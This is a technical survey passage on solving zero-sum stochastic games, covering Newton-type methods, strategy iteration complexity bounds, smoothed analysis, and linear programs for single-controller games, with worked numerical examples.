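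The overshooting comes from changes in the slope of T(v), which is 3/4 below v = 6, 1/4 between 6 and 10, and 3/4 above 10. The solution lies on the flatter middle part, but a tangent to either steep part gives a next guess on the other side of the solution. Any starting guess strictly between 6 and 10 leads to the answer in one step, and any guess below 6 or above 10 leads into the cycle. With a single player, T is a maximum of straight lines, so it bends in only one direction and Newton's method, which is then ordinary policy iteration, cannot cycle in this way. Hoffman and Karp's method, with the row player's strategy fixed, solves the game in one step because the best response to row 1 is column 2, which gives a value of 6/(1 − 1/4) = 8.

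Newton's method is guaranteed to converge if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, the limit that Vrieze gives. Let E be the largest error in the current guess of the values. Solving the stage games with the guess as continuation values gives results within γE of the true values. If the players keep the same mixed strategies but the true values replace the guess, the results change by at most another γE. One round of these strategies, followed by the true values, therefore gives results within 2γE of the true values. When the strategies are played forever, these errors add up to at most 2γE/(1 − γ), which is less than E when γ < 1/3. Few games in practice have a discount factor this low, which corresponds to a horizon of less than one and a half rounds.

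Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak also proved convergence when actions have little influence on transitions. In Raghavan's statement of the theorem, the bound applies to the sum, over possible next states, of the difference between each state's highest and lowest probability across the joint actions. This sum must not exceed (1 − γ)/γ in any current state. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 1/9, so the players could hardly affect which state comes next.

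### Shorter steps, and a method with a valid proof

Filar and Tolwinski (1991), in *On the Algorithm of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak*, tried to prevent cycling by shortening steps that go too far. The residual at a state is the change that a sweep would make to the current guess there, and it is zero in every state only at the solution. Their method tries the full Newton step and checks whether the sum of the squared residuals falls by enough. If not, it shortens the step by a fixed factor and checks again. In the cycling game, the full step from 12 to 4 leaves the size of the residual at 2, so the test rejects it. Halving the step leads to 8, the exact value.

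This line search does not always converge. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6, refuting a convergence theorem that had been in the literature for more than thirty years. States 2 and 3 are absorbing, and the row player receives −1/2 per step in state 2 and 1/2 per step in state 3. In state 1, the column player chooses which of the two comes next, and the row player receives −√2/2 either way.

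With an initial guess of zero, the two choices in state 1 are tied. Suppose the algorithm picks state 3. The Newton direction then raises the guess for state 3 and lowers the guess for state 2, so after a step of any length the column player prefers state 2. The residual in state 1 grows faster than the other two shrink. For a fraction α of the full step, the sum of squared residuals changes by about 0.12α + 1.13α², which is positive for every α above zero, so the line search keeps shortening the step and never accepts one. With full Newton steps, the algorithm would switch to state 2 on the second step and find the exact solution.

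The original proof fails because the sum of squares has kinks where the optimal mixed strategies change abruptly, and at a kink the Newton direction may offer no acceptable step. Filar and Tolwinski's theorem required a particular constant starting guess instead of zero, but Badger and colleagues give a variant with γ = 0.8 that also stalls from that guess.

Their own remedy, residual conditioned policy iteration, uses sweeps as a fallback. It computes the Newton step and accepts it if the largest residual has fallen to at most γ times its previous size. Otherwise, one version applies sweeps to the new guess until the residual is small enough, and another discards the new guess and performs one sweep from the old one. A sweep always shrinks the largest residual to at most γ times its previous size, so every step does too. The bound on the number of steps is therefore the same as for value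 iteration, although each step also includes a linear solve. In the cycling game, the version that discards bad steps accepts the move from 0 to 12, rejects the move from 12 to 4 and sweeps to 10 instead. It reaches 8 one or two steps later, depending on how it breaks a tie at 10.

### Why the methods do not normally finish exactly

Policy iteration for an MDP terminates because each step improves the strategy and there are finitely many pure stationary strategies. This argument does not apply to simultaneous-move games, where the strategies fixed at each step are mixed strategies, of which there are infinitely many.

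Starting from a guess of zero, neither Hoffman and Karp's method nor Newton's method ever finishes on the running example, because the game's value is irrational. If the guess is rational, so are the entries of the stage games, the mixed strategies and the solution of the linear equations, so every later guess is rational too. Federgruen concludes more generally that no algorithm using finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can solve every two-player zero-sum discounted game exactly. Some of these games can be solved exactly this way, such as the cycling game, where pure strategies are optimal.

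In practice, a program stops when its error bound is small enough. Both methods solve the stage games at each step, which amounts to a sweep, so the bounds from the smallest and largest change take almost no extra computation. If Newton's method cycles, the program can detect it because the bounds stop tightening.

### Fictitious play: cheaper steps, but many more of them

Fictitious play doesn't require solving linear programs or linear systems. Brown proposed it for matrix games around 1950. Two imaginary players repeat the game, and each picks the action that would have done best against the opponent's past choices. Vrieze and Tijs extended it to discounted stochastic games in 1982.

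For each state, the algorithm keeps a running total for every row and every column, which records how that action would have fared against the opponent's past choices. It also keeps an estimate of the state's value, which must start at or above the true value. In round τ it does the following in every state:

1. Pick the row with the highest total and the column with the lowest.
2. Divide the highest row total by τ. If the result is below the current value estimate, make it the new estimate.
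3. Using the new estimates, compute the chosen row and the chosen column of the stage game, and add them to the totals.

Vrieze proves that the estimates converge to the true values. If the frequencies of past choices also converge, their limits are optimal mixed strategies. Computing one row and one column of each state's stage game takes about 2·S²·A multiplications, compared with S²·A² for computing every stage game in full.

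The drawback is slow convergence. Vrieze carries over a bound Shapiro proved for matrix games. With three actions per player, the bound shrinks only as τ^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In the running example, if the estimate for state 1 starts at 6 and ties are broken in favour of the first action, the estimate is still 2.81 in the tenth round, whereas a single sweep of value iteration from 6 gives 2.4.

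Vrieze suggested that the method might compete with value iteration because each round takes so little computation. That seems plausible only when low accuracy is enough or linear programs are unusually slow to solve. The method is also useful when the payoffs and transition probabilities are only estimates, because it still converges as long as the estimates converge to the true values.

### When the linear solve costs too much

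Newton's method needs fewer sweeps than value iteration, but it must solve a linear system at every step, and the work this takes grows with the cube of the number of states. The table gives a rough estimate of the number of states at which the two methods need the same number of multiplications, beyond which Newton's method loses its advantage. The estimate assumes three actions per player and five Newton steps, about as many as the small examples needed. It also assumes that value iteration runs for the full number of sweeps that guarantees a millionfold reduction in error. In the last column, each joint action can lead to only five next states, but the linear solver ignores this.

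| γ | Sweeps of value iteration | Break-even, dense game | Break-even, sparse game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 132 | 660 states | 57 states |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 7,400 states | 190 states |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 75,000 states | 610 states |

Below the break-even size, Newton's method takes less computation than value iteration. The true break-even sizes are higher because the calculation leaves out the linear programs, which value iteration must solve in every sweep, but they are lower for games in which value iteration converges faster than its bound. For a large sparse game, the linear solver should use the zeros in the transition matrix to save work, or approximate the solution by repeated updates with both strategies fixed.

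### Published timings

The oldest comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Jain (1971) programmed Hoffman and Karp's method and a competing method by Nair, Rao and Chandrasekaran for games without discounting. Hoffman and Karp's method took nearly 2.6 times as long, because it needed more iterations and each iteration took longer. In Breton's later tests, the Newton-type method also did better whenever it converged.

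Badger and colleagues give much more useful figures. They generated random games in which each player had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 actions in each state. The smaller games had 20 to 100 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99, and the larger ones had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. They also tested a method from *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023), which adds a fixed number of quick evaluation updates between sweeps of value iteration. The table gives median times in seconds. A dash marks methods that were too slow for the larger set.

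| Method | 20–100 states | 200–1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | – |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | – |
| Newton | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Residual conditioned policy iteration | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Newton's method was about 11 times as fast as value iteration on the smaller games and 110 times as fast on the larger ones. The larger games also had higher discount factors, so size alone does not explain the wider gap. Newton's method was still faster at 1,000 states, even though the time for its linear solve grows cubically with the number of states, which fits the estimate for dense games. These medians pool all the discount factors, so they do not show how much of the speedup comes from long horizons.

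The safeguards added almost no running time in these tests. Badger and colleagues also solved inventory problems in which the opponent is an adversarial nature that chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. On problems with 40 to 200 states, value iteration took a median of more than six and a half hours, while the Newton-type methods took less than a minute and a half. Plain Newton's method cycled on some of these problems, but residual conditioned policy iteration, which includes the safeguards, did not.

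## Games in which the players take turns: steps needed as states and discount factor grow

In a zero-sum game whose players take turns, neither player needs to randomise, and policy iteration reaches the exact solution after finitely many steps. Researchers also know much more about the number of steps than they do for games with simultaneous moves. The number grows modestly with the size of the game when the discount factor is fixed, but it can grow exponentially as the discount factor approaches one. Several algorithms from late 2026 avoid this exponential growth, at least in theory.

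We call the players the maximiser and the minimiser. S is again the number of states, and m is the total number of actions across all states.

### Why policy iteration finishes exactly

At Shapley's fixed point, each state's value equals the value of its stage game. If only one player moves in a state, a single action attains that value, and choosing such an action in every state gives optimal pure strategies. The values under two pure strategies solve a system of linear equations, so they are rational whenever the payoffs, probabilities and γ are rational. Turn-based games with rational inputs therefore avoid the irrational values that prevent algorithms from reaching an exact solution in simultaneous-move games.

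Value iteration no longer needs linear programs, and a sweep takes only m·S multiplications, but the number of sweeps still grows with the horizon. Policy iteration, which researchers on these games usually call strategy iteration, is Hoffman and Karp's method without the mixing:

1. Choose any pure strategy for the maximiser.
2. Find the minimiser's best response by solving an MDP, and compute the value of every state.
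3. For each of the maximiser's actions, compute its advantage: today's payoff plus γ times the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.
4. If no advantage is positive, stop. Otherwise, in every state where some action has a positive advantage, switch to the action with the largest one, and return to step 2.

With no minimiser, this is Howard's policy iteration for MDPs. A game with two states and γ = 0.9 shows how it works:

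| State | Who moves | Action | Payoff to the maximiser | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximiser | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Maximiser | Go | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Minimiser | Keep | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Minimiser | Return | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the maximiser starts with "stay", which gives state 1 a value of 10. The minimiser's best response in state 2 is "return", which gives state 2 a value of 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, whereas "keep" would give it 20. "Go" now has an advantage of 0.9 × 13 − 10 = 1.7, so the maximiser switches. The minimiser's best response changes to "keep", and the values of states 1 and 2 rise to 18 and 20. "Stay" then has an advantage of 1 + 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −0.8, so the algorithm stops with the exact solution.

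Starting from zero, value iteration picks the right action in both states from the third sweep onwards. Its estimate for state 2 is still only 5.42 then, and the error after n sweeps is 20 × 0.9ⁿ. Later sweeps refine the values of strategies it has already found.

The algorithm stops when its strategies pass the one-round equilibrium check from the first section. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) prove the check correct directly for turn-based games in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*. Each switch raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier strategy and must stop. This argument alone gives no useful limit on the running time, because the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of states.

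### A bound for a fixed discount factor

Hansen and colleagues prove that strategy iteration stops after at most

O( m/(1 − γ) · log(S/(1 − γ)) )

steps. For any fixed γ, this makes it strongly polynomial, meaning that a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of arithmetic operations, however many digits the payoffs have. Ye had earlier proved a bound S times as large for MDPs, using linear-programming duality. Nobody had a compact linear program for two-player turn-based games, so Hansen and colleagues replaced the duality argument with direct comparisons of values.

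The proof tracks how long a bad action can survive. Let v* be the true values, and define the loss of a maximiser's action as the amount the maximiser gives up by taking it once and playing optimally afterwards. Optimal actions have a loss of zero. The shortfall of a strategy at a state is the difference between the state's true value and what the strategy guarantees there. Three facts connect losses and shortfalls:

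- A strategy that uses an action with loss ℓ at some state has a shortfall of at least ℓ there, because the minimiser can reply with an optimal strategy.
- If the largest loss among a strategy's actions is ℓ, its shortfall is at most ℓ/(1 − γ) anywhere, since the maximiser loses at most ℓ in each round.
- Each step of strategy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ, because the new strategy guarantees at least as much as a sweep of value iteration would give.

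If ℓ is the largest loss of any action in the current strategy, the largest shortfall is at most ℓ/(1 − γ) now and at most γᵏℓ/(1 − γ) after k steps. Once γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, this limit is below ℓ, so no later strategy can contain the action with that loss. The same argument then applies to the worst action in the new strategy. Every k steps therefore eliminate at least one non-optimal action permanently, where k is about ln(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ). Measuring the error by its largest value over the states, as here, removes S from the logarithm.

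The table evaluates both versions for a game with 100 states and three actions per state. Each player controls 50 states, so the maximiser has at most 100 non-optimal actions. The second column uses natural logarithms and omits the unspecified constant in the published bound.

| γ | m/(1 − γ) · ln(S/(1 − γ)) | Steps to eliminate one action | Limit from the elimination argument |
|---|---|---|---|
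| 0.9 | 20,700 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 million | 6,905 | 690,500 |

Between the rows, the horizon grows a hundredfold and the bounds grow by somewhat more. Doubling the number of states, with three actions in each, roughly doubles the bounds. Each step also requires solving the minimiser's MDP, which policy iteration can do within a similar bound.

These bounds are pessimistic. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) describes strategy iteration as remarkably efficient in practice, and in the two-state game it needed only one switch. The bounds are most useful as a guarantee that the number of steps cannot be very large when the discount factor is moderate.

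### What happens as the discount factor approaches one

Adding digits to γ lengthens the input only slightly but can make the horizon exponentially longer, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Hansen and colleagues note that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed, and that examples by Friedmann for two-player games and by Fearnley for MDPs show it can take exponential time when γ is part of the input.

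Until the maximiser is playing optimally, at least one action of an optimal strategy has a positive advantage. Switching to such actions one at a time would therefore reach an optimal strategy after at most one switch per state. But the optimal actions are not known in advance, and the size of an action's advantage can be a misleading guide to them.

Typical bad examples work like a binary counter. Each level of the game stores one bit in the maximiser's choice of action, and following the largest advantage takes the strategy through every combination of bits. Qiao and Yao (2026), in *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex*, build such a counter for Dantzig's rule, without random transitions. The rule switches only the action with the largest advantage before recomputing the minimiser's best response. With k levels, their game has 6k + 6 states and 12k + 8 actions,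 and the rule makes exactly 2ᵏ⁺¹ − k − 2 switches. At k = 20, that is more than two million switches in a game with 126 states.

Dantzig's rule is slow here because the minimiser can send play back to an earlier state. This option limits how large an action's advantage appears, which changes the order in which the maximiser switches, but it doesn't change the value of any fixed maximiser strategy at the original states. Without the option, the rule needs only k switches from the same starting strategy. Judging each candidate switch by the total gain after the minimiser has responded does not help, because Qiao and Yao construct a second family of games on which that rule, Dantzig's rule and any mixture of the two take exponentially many switches.

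For a single player, the number of steps depends on the switching rule. Post and Ye proved that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial for deterministic MDPs at any discount factor, with a bound of O(S³m² log² S) switches. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that Howard's method, which switches in every state at once, can take exponentially many steps on deterministic discounted MDPs when γ is part of the input. The table shows the worst cases when transitions are deterministic and γ can be arbitrarily close to one.

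| Switching rule | One player | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in every state at once | Exponential | Exponential |
| Only the action with the largest advantage | Polynomial | Exponential |

These examples matter less at ordinary discount factors. Qiao and Yao's construction with 20 levels works at horizons of about 17 billion rounds or more, while γ = 0.999 gives a horizon of 1,000. Post and Ye's guarantee is also useful only at very long horizons. For 100 states and 300 actions, it is about 2 × 10¹² switches, ignoring constants, and the fixed-discount bound is smaller until the horizon reaches roughly 270 million rounds.

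A game on which strategy iteration is slow can still be easy to solve another way. Qiao and Yao show how to solve their counter games for Dantzig's rule in a number of operations proportional to S + m. They split the game into components, each a set of states that can all reach one another, and solve the last components first, so that every exit from a component leads to a state whose value is already known.

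Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, apply this idea to deterministic games in which no cycle contains actions of both players. Each component is then an MDP, and solving them backwards takes O(S³m² log² S) simplex steps at any discount factor. Chess and Go fit this description if forbidden repetitions are modelled as terminal states. They also prove that strategy iteration on the whole game, without looking for components, is strongly polynomial in this class, but with a much larger bound of O(S⁶m⁴ log⁴ S). Checking a turn-based game for components before running any solver is therefore worthwhile.

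### Why the bad cases are rare when transitions are deterministic

Examples that take exponentially many steps depend on precisely chosen payoffs. Smoothed analysis tests how fragile these examples are by bounding the running time after random noise slightly changes each payoff in a game chosen by an adversary. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst cases.

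Two groups independently extended it to all deterministic turn-based games in 2026. In Asadi and colleagues' model, the adversary picks the graph, the discount factor and payoffs between −1 and 1, and the noise is independent for each action. They prove that a version of strategy iteration has an expected running time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in two parameters of the noise. One limits how concentrated the noise may be, and the other limits how often it takes extreme values. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation ρ. They prove a bound polynomial in S and 1/ρ that holds with high probability, both for policy iteration and for a version of value iteration.

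The high-probability bound could hold even if a few noisy games took exponentially long and made the average running time exponential. The bound on the expected time rules this out. A randomised algorithm that runs for too long can restart with new random choices, but a restart would not change the noise here because it is part of the game.

This is because noise makes near-ties between strategies unlikely. Without near-ties, the optimal strategies stop changing once the horizon is moderately long, so a solver can find them at a smaller discount factor and check that they are still optimal at the game's actual one. In the two-state game above, "go" and "keep" are optimal for every γ above 0.5, so a program could find them at γ = 0.6, then confirm them at γ = 0.999999 by computing their values and testing the other two actions. Loff and Skomra prove that the horizon only has to be polynomially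 long in a well-conditioned game, whereas it may have to be exponentially long in the worst case. Asadi and colleagues use a sequence of discount factors, each with a horizon about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

This explanation has two limits. First, it assumes that payoffs are noisy, such as measured profits or travel times, but many games have payoffs of exactly 0 or 1 by design, which makes ties common. Second, it may fail when transitions are random. Asadi and colleagues point out that Christ and Yannakakis proved a superpolynomial lower bound in 2023 for the smoothed running time of policy iteration on MDPs. Even with one player, then, policy iteration has slow cases that remain slow after small changes in the data. Other algorithms may still solve those problems quickly.

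### Halving the gap at any discount factor

Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that a different algorithm solves any deterministic turn-based discounted game exactly. The number of operations it needs is polynomial in S + m, whatever the payoffs and however close γ is to one.

Their algorithm keeps a pure strategy for each player. Let L(s) be the payoff that the maximiser's strategy guarantees from state s, and U(s) the most the minimiser can lose from s with their strategy. The value of the game from s lies between L(s) and U(s). Computing L and U means solving two deterministic MDPs. This is possible at any γ because, against a fixed strategy, the opponent has a best response that follows a path of fewer than S steps into a loop of at most S steps. The algorithm finds this response by comparing the best path and loop of each length.

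Let W be the largest gap U(s) − L(s). A round then goes as follows:

1. Take the midpoint y = (L + U)/2 as a guess at the values, and set H = W/4.
2. For each action, compute the error c = r + γy(s′) − y(s), where r is its payoff and s′ the next state.
3. Find corrections u that satisfy u(s) = best of c + u(s′), where "best" is the maximum or the minimum depending on who moves. Replace any result above H by H and any result below −H by −H.
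4. Set the lower target to y + u − H and the upper target to y + u + H.
5. Where the lower target exceeds L, give the maximiser the action that was best in step 3. Where the upper target is below U, do the same for the minimiser. Leave all other actions unchanged.

The maximiser's new strategy guarantees a payoff of at least the lower target in every state, and the minimiser's new strategy keeps the payoff at or below the upper target. The targets are 2H = W/2 apart, so the gap falls by at least half.

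To see why the guarantee holds, consider a state where the maximiser aims for the lower target z = y + u − H because it exceeds L. The correction there cannot be −H, since z would then be y − W/2, which is at most L. The equation in step 3 therefore ensures that c + u(s′) is at least u(s) for the chosen action. One round of that action, followed by the lower target at the next state, exceeds the lower target at the current state by

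r + γz(s′) − z(s) = [c + u(s′) − u(s)] + (1 − γ)(H − u(s′)).

Both terms are at least zero, because no correction exceeds H. When the minimiser moves, the same inequality holds for every available action. If the next state has a guarantee L above its target, using L there only helps. The maximiser can therefore secure the target in one round and again in every later round. The discount factor appears only in the last term, which is never negative, so the gap halves whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999999. By contrast, a sweep of value iteration guarantees only a reduction by the factor γ.

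In the two-state game, suppose the maximiser starts with "stay" and the minimiser with "return". The maximiser's strategy guarantees payoffs of 10 and 13 in the two states, and the minimiser's strategy limits them to 18.95 and 21.05, so the largest gap is 8.95. In the first round, both corrections equal H, which switches the maximiser to "go" and reduces the largest gap to 1.05. In the second round, both corrections equal −H, and the minimiser switches to "keep". The upper and lower bounds now agree, at 18 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the algorithm stops with the exact solution.

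Repeatedly halving the gap would not by itself produce an exact answer. Lu and colleagues show that the gaps between pairs of pure strategies can lie only in a polynomial number of ranges, and that the algorithm crosses each range in polynomially many halvings. No gaps are possible between these ranges, so the algorithm jumps from one range to the next. Step 3 is the hardest. Its equation has no discount factor to make it a contraction, and Lu and colleagues solve it by adapting a search method from OpenAI.

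The method also extends to games with k random states, where chance picks the next state. The extension replaces one random state at a time with a final payoff of unknown size and runs the deterministic solver, settling each comparison as it arises. The theorem shows that exact solutions for the mean payoff (the long-run average) take at most N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N = S + m + 2. This bound does not depend on the sizes of the payoffs or on the transition probabilities.

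The exponent doubles with every additional random state, so the algorithm is polynomial only if k, the number of random states, is fixed. A random state is a point where chance moves, so each ordinary action with an uncertain outcome usually needs its own. A game with 300 such actions could have k = 300, which is far too large for this result to be useful.

### Linear programming and one-player problems at any discount factor

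For MDPs, random transitions are much less of an obstacle because the problem can be written as a linear program. Its variables are the values v(s), and it minimises their sum subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. Any values that meet these constraints are at least the true values, so the smallest sum gives the true values exactly. The program has S variables and m constraints, and γ appears only in the coefficients.

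From around 1980, algorithms could solve linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of operations grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for them. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this settles one of the two big open problems in optimisation. MDPs with random transitions can therefore also be solved in strongly polynomial time, at any discount factor. Post and Ye had shown this only for deterministic transitions.

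OpenAI's other result that week is about the simplex method, which moves between corners of the region that the constraints define. In some regions, two corners are so far apart that no path along the edges between them has polynomial length. MDPs cannot be among these examples, because the corners in the dual of the program above correspond to pure strategies, and changing one action at a time connects any two of them in at most S moves. Exponential running times for policy iteration on MDPs therefore come from the switching rule, not from a lack of short paths. Huiberts also thinks the distance result has limited practical relevance, partly because real simplex software slightly perturbs the data.

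A two-player turn-based game does not fit into the same linear program, because the minimiser's states need constraints in the opposite direction and minimising the sum of the values no longer gives the solution. Strongly polynomial linear programming can still compute the minimiser's exact best response in each step of strategy iteration at any γ, but it does not reduce the number of steps.

### Two players and random transitions

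For two-player games with random transitions and γ in the input, the best general bounds were for a long time subexponential, growing faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential function. These bounds come from algorithms that choose their steps at random. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) gives the best such bound and a simple method. The algorithm removes a random action that the maximiser's current strategy does not use and solves the smaller game recursively. If the removed action does not improve the resulting strategy, the game is solved. Otherwise, the algorithm switches to that action and starts again on the whole game.

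If the maximiser has n states with a actions in each, the expected running time is e^O(√(n ln a)), whatever the discount factor. With two actions per state, the expected number of steps is at most about e^(2√n). For 100 such states, this bound is about 5 × 10⁸, while the maximiser has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ pure strategies.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on the night of 6 October 2026 (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. For turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games, Lu and colleagues describe a deterministic algorithm that finds every state with a value of at least zero in 2^O((log L)²) bit operations, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the game. This bound equals L^O(log L), which is slightly above polynomial.

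The result is about averages, but it carries over to discounted games. Andersson and Miltersen proved that discounted, mean-payoff and simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target state, are equally hard up to polynomial factors when the data are in binary. The direction needed here is easy to check. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and add two states that play never leaves, "win" and "lose". Whenever a player takes an action with payoff r, let the game

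- continue as before with probability γ,
- move to "win" with probability (1 − γ)r, and
- move to "lose" with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r).

The probability of ending in "win" then satisfies the same equations as the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ. In the two-state game, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives winning probabilities of 0.45 and 0.5, which correspond to the values 18 and 20.

We can decide whether a winning probability is at least q by paying 1 − q per round in "win", −q per round in "lose" and nothing elsewhere. The average payoff is then the winning probability minus q, and OpenAI's algorithm can decide whether it is at least 0. Repeatedly halving the range for q finds the exact winning probability, which is a fraction with polynomially many digits. The conversion lengthens the input only polynomially, so the running time stays quasipolynomial. Discounted turn-based games with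 random transitions thus have a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm even when γ is part of the input.

This is mainly a theoretical advance. For a 1,000-bit input, 2^((log₂ L)²) is about 10³⁰, so Zwick's bound is far smaller for many games of moderate size. Strategy iteration has a smaller bound than either when the horizon is reasonably short.

Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, dated 28 November 2026, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, alongside new results on linear programming. Earlier that year, Zwick had called the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem. By Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence, a polynomial algorithm for any of the three kinds of game also gives one for discounted games with γ in binary. An algorithm that is polynomial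 in this sense may still need more operations as the number of digits in the data grows, unlike the algorithm by Lu and colleagues for deterministic games.

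## Exact solutions: linear programs, and games with irrational values

Algorithms limited to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can solve some simultaneous-move games exactly, but not the two-state example, whose value is irrational. They can solve a game exactly only if it has what Raghavan calls the orderfield property, meaning that these operations can produce at least one solution from the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor. If those inputs are all rational, a game with this property has at least one solution made up entirely of rational numbers.

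The two-state example lacks this property because the row player's guarantee contains a product of two unknowns, the probability p of row 1 and the value v of another round in state 1. Eliminating p leaves a quadratic equation for v, which produces the √13 in the solution.

### Classes of games with rational solutions

Some restrictions on the payoffs and transitions remove such products. Raghavan lists five classes of two-player games that have the property.

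| Class | Restriction | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller | The same player's actions determine the transitions in every state | Zero-sum and general-sum |
| Turn-based | At most one player has a choice in each state | Zero-sum and general-sum |
| Separable | Payoffs are a state part plus an action part, and transitions depend only on the actions | Zero-sum and general-sum |
| Switching control | In each state, at most one player's actions determine the transitions | Zero-sum |
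| Additive | Payoffs and transition probabilities are sums of one part per player | Zero-sum |

The two-state example belongs to none of them, because both players' choices together determine whether play stays in state 1. With three or more players, even a one-shot game can have only irrational equilibria.

The property guarantees a finite method, but not a fast one. A program could list all strategy profiles whose probabilities are fractions and apply the one-round equilibrium check to each until one passed, but this would take far too long. Raghavan still described finding efficient algorithms for switching-control games, which include all single-controller and turn-based games, as an open problem.

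Separable zero-sum games are the easiest to solve, because each reduces to a single matrix game, however many states it has. The payoff has the form c(s) + ρ(a, b), and the transition probabilities P(s′ | a, b) depend only on the actions. The state only adds c(s) to every entry of its stage game, so the value of state s is c(s) + K, where K is the same for all states. Substituting this into Shapley's equation gives K = w/(1 − γ), where w is the value of the matrix game with entries ρ(a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | a, b) c(s′).

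### When one player controls the transitions

Suppose the column player's actions alone determine the next state. Parthasarathy and Raghavan showed that a single linear program then solves the zero-sum game. Its unknowns are a value v(s) for each state and the row player's probabilities xₐ(s). It maximises Σ v(s) subject to

Σ xₐ(s) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) ≥ v(s)

for every state s and column b, with the probabilities in each state nonnegative and adding up to one.

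The constraints are linear because the row player's mix does not affect the transitions. In an unrestricted game, P would also depend on a, and the second term would contain products of xₐ(s) and v(s′). Any feasible v is at most the true value, because the row player can secure v by using the mix x in every round. The true values and an optimal strategy are also feasible, so maximizing the sum gives the true values.

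With 100 states and three actions per player, the program has 400 unknowns and 400 constraints, not counting nonnegativity. For the same game at γ = 0.999, value iteration may need to solve more than a million small linear programs and would still only approximate the answer. The strongly polynomial linear programming algorithm of November 2026 also solves these games at any γ.

Raghavan gives an example with two states. In both, column 1 leads to state 1 and column 2 to state 2.

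| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, row 1 | 3 | 4 |
| State 1, row 2 | 7 | 0 |
| State 2, row 1 | 4 | 1 |
| State 2, row 2 | 0 | 5 |

At the optimum all four inequalities hold with equality. Solving them gives values of 3/(1 − γ) + 1/2 and 3/(1 − γ) − 1/2. The row player chooses row 1 with probability (7 + γ)/8 in state 1 and (5 − γ)/8 in state 2. At γ = 0.9 the values are 30.5 and 29.5, and the probabilities are 0.9875 and 0.5125.

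The dual program gives the column player's strategy. Its variable y_b(s) is the discounted number of times that play is in state s and the column player picks b, summed over one run of the game from each starting state. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the probability of picking b there. At γ = 0.9, all four counts in the example are 5, so the column player picks each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

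This mix is optimal at every discount factor, although the row player's optimal mix changes with γ. Raghavan notes that the controlling player always has a stationary strategy that remains optimal for every γ close enough to one. The other player may not have one.

### Single-controller games that are not zero-sum

If the players' interests are not opposed, no single sum of values identifies the solution, but the problem is still simpler when one player controls the transitions. If player 2 controls them, player 1 cannot influence which states come next and so only needs a best reply for the current round in each state, while player 2 still has to plan ahead.

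Nowak and Raghavan (1993), in *A finite step algorithm via a bimatrix game*, use this to turn the stochastic game into a one-shot game in which each player's actions are their pure stationary strategies from the stochastic game. For each pair of strategies, player 1 receives the single-round payoff summed over all states, and player 2 receives the full discounted payoff summed over all starting states. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which moves between corners of the players' strategy sets much as the simplex method does, finds an exact equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the corresponding equilibrium of the stochastic game, the probability that a player chooses an action in a given state is the total probability of the pure strategies that choose that action there.

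The translation works because player 1's mix does not affect how often play visits each state. Player 2's payoff is therefore the same whether player 1 picks a pure strategy at the start or randomises afresh in each state. Every pure strategy player 2 uses must be a best response in the resulting MDP, so each of its actions satisfies the Bellman equation, as does any state-by-state mixture of these actions.

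Nowak and Raghavan solve a game with three states, two actions per player in each state and γ = 0.8. Each player has 2³ = 8 pure stationary strategies, so the one-shot game is 8 by 8. In the equilibrium they find, player 1 chooses row 1 with probability 600/1613 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and 192/1613 in state 3. Player 2 chooses column 1 with probability 7/13 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and 4/7 in state 3.

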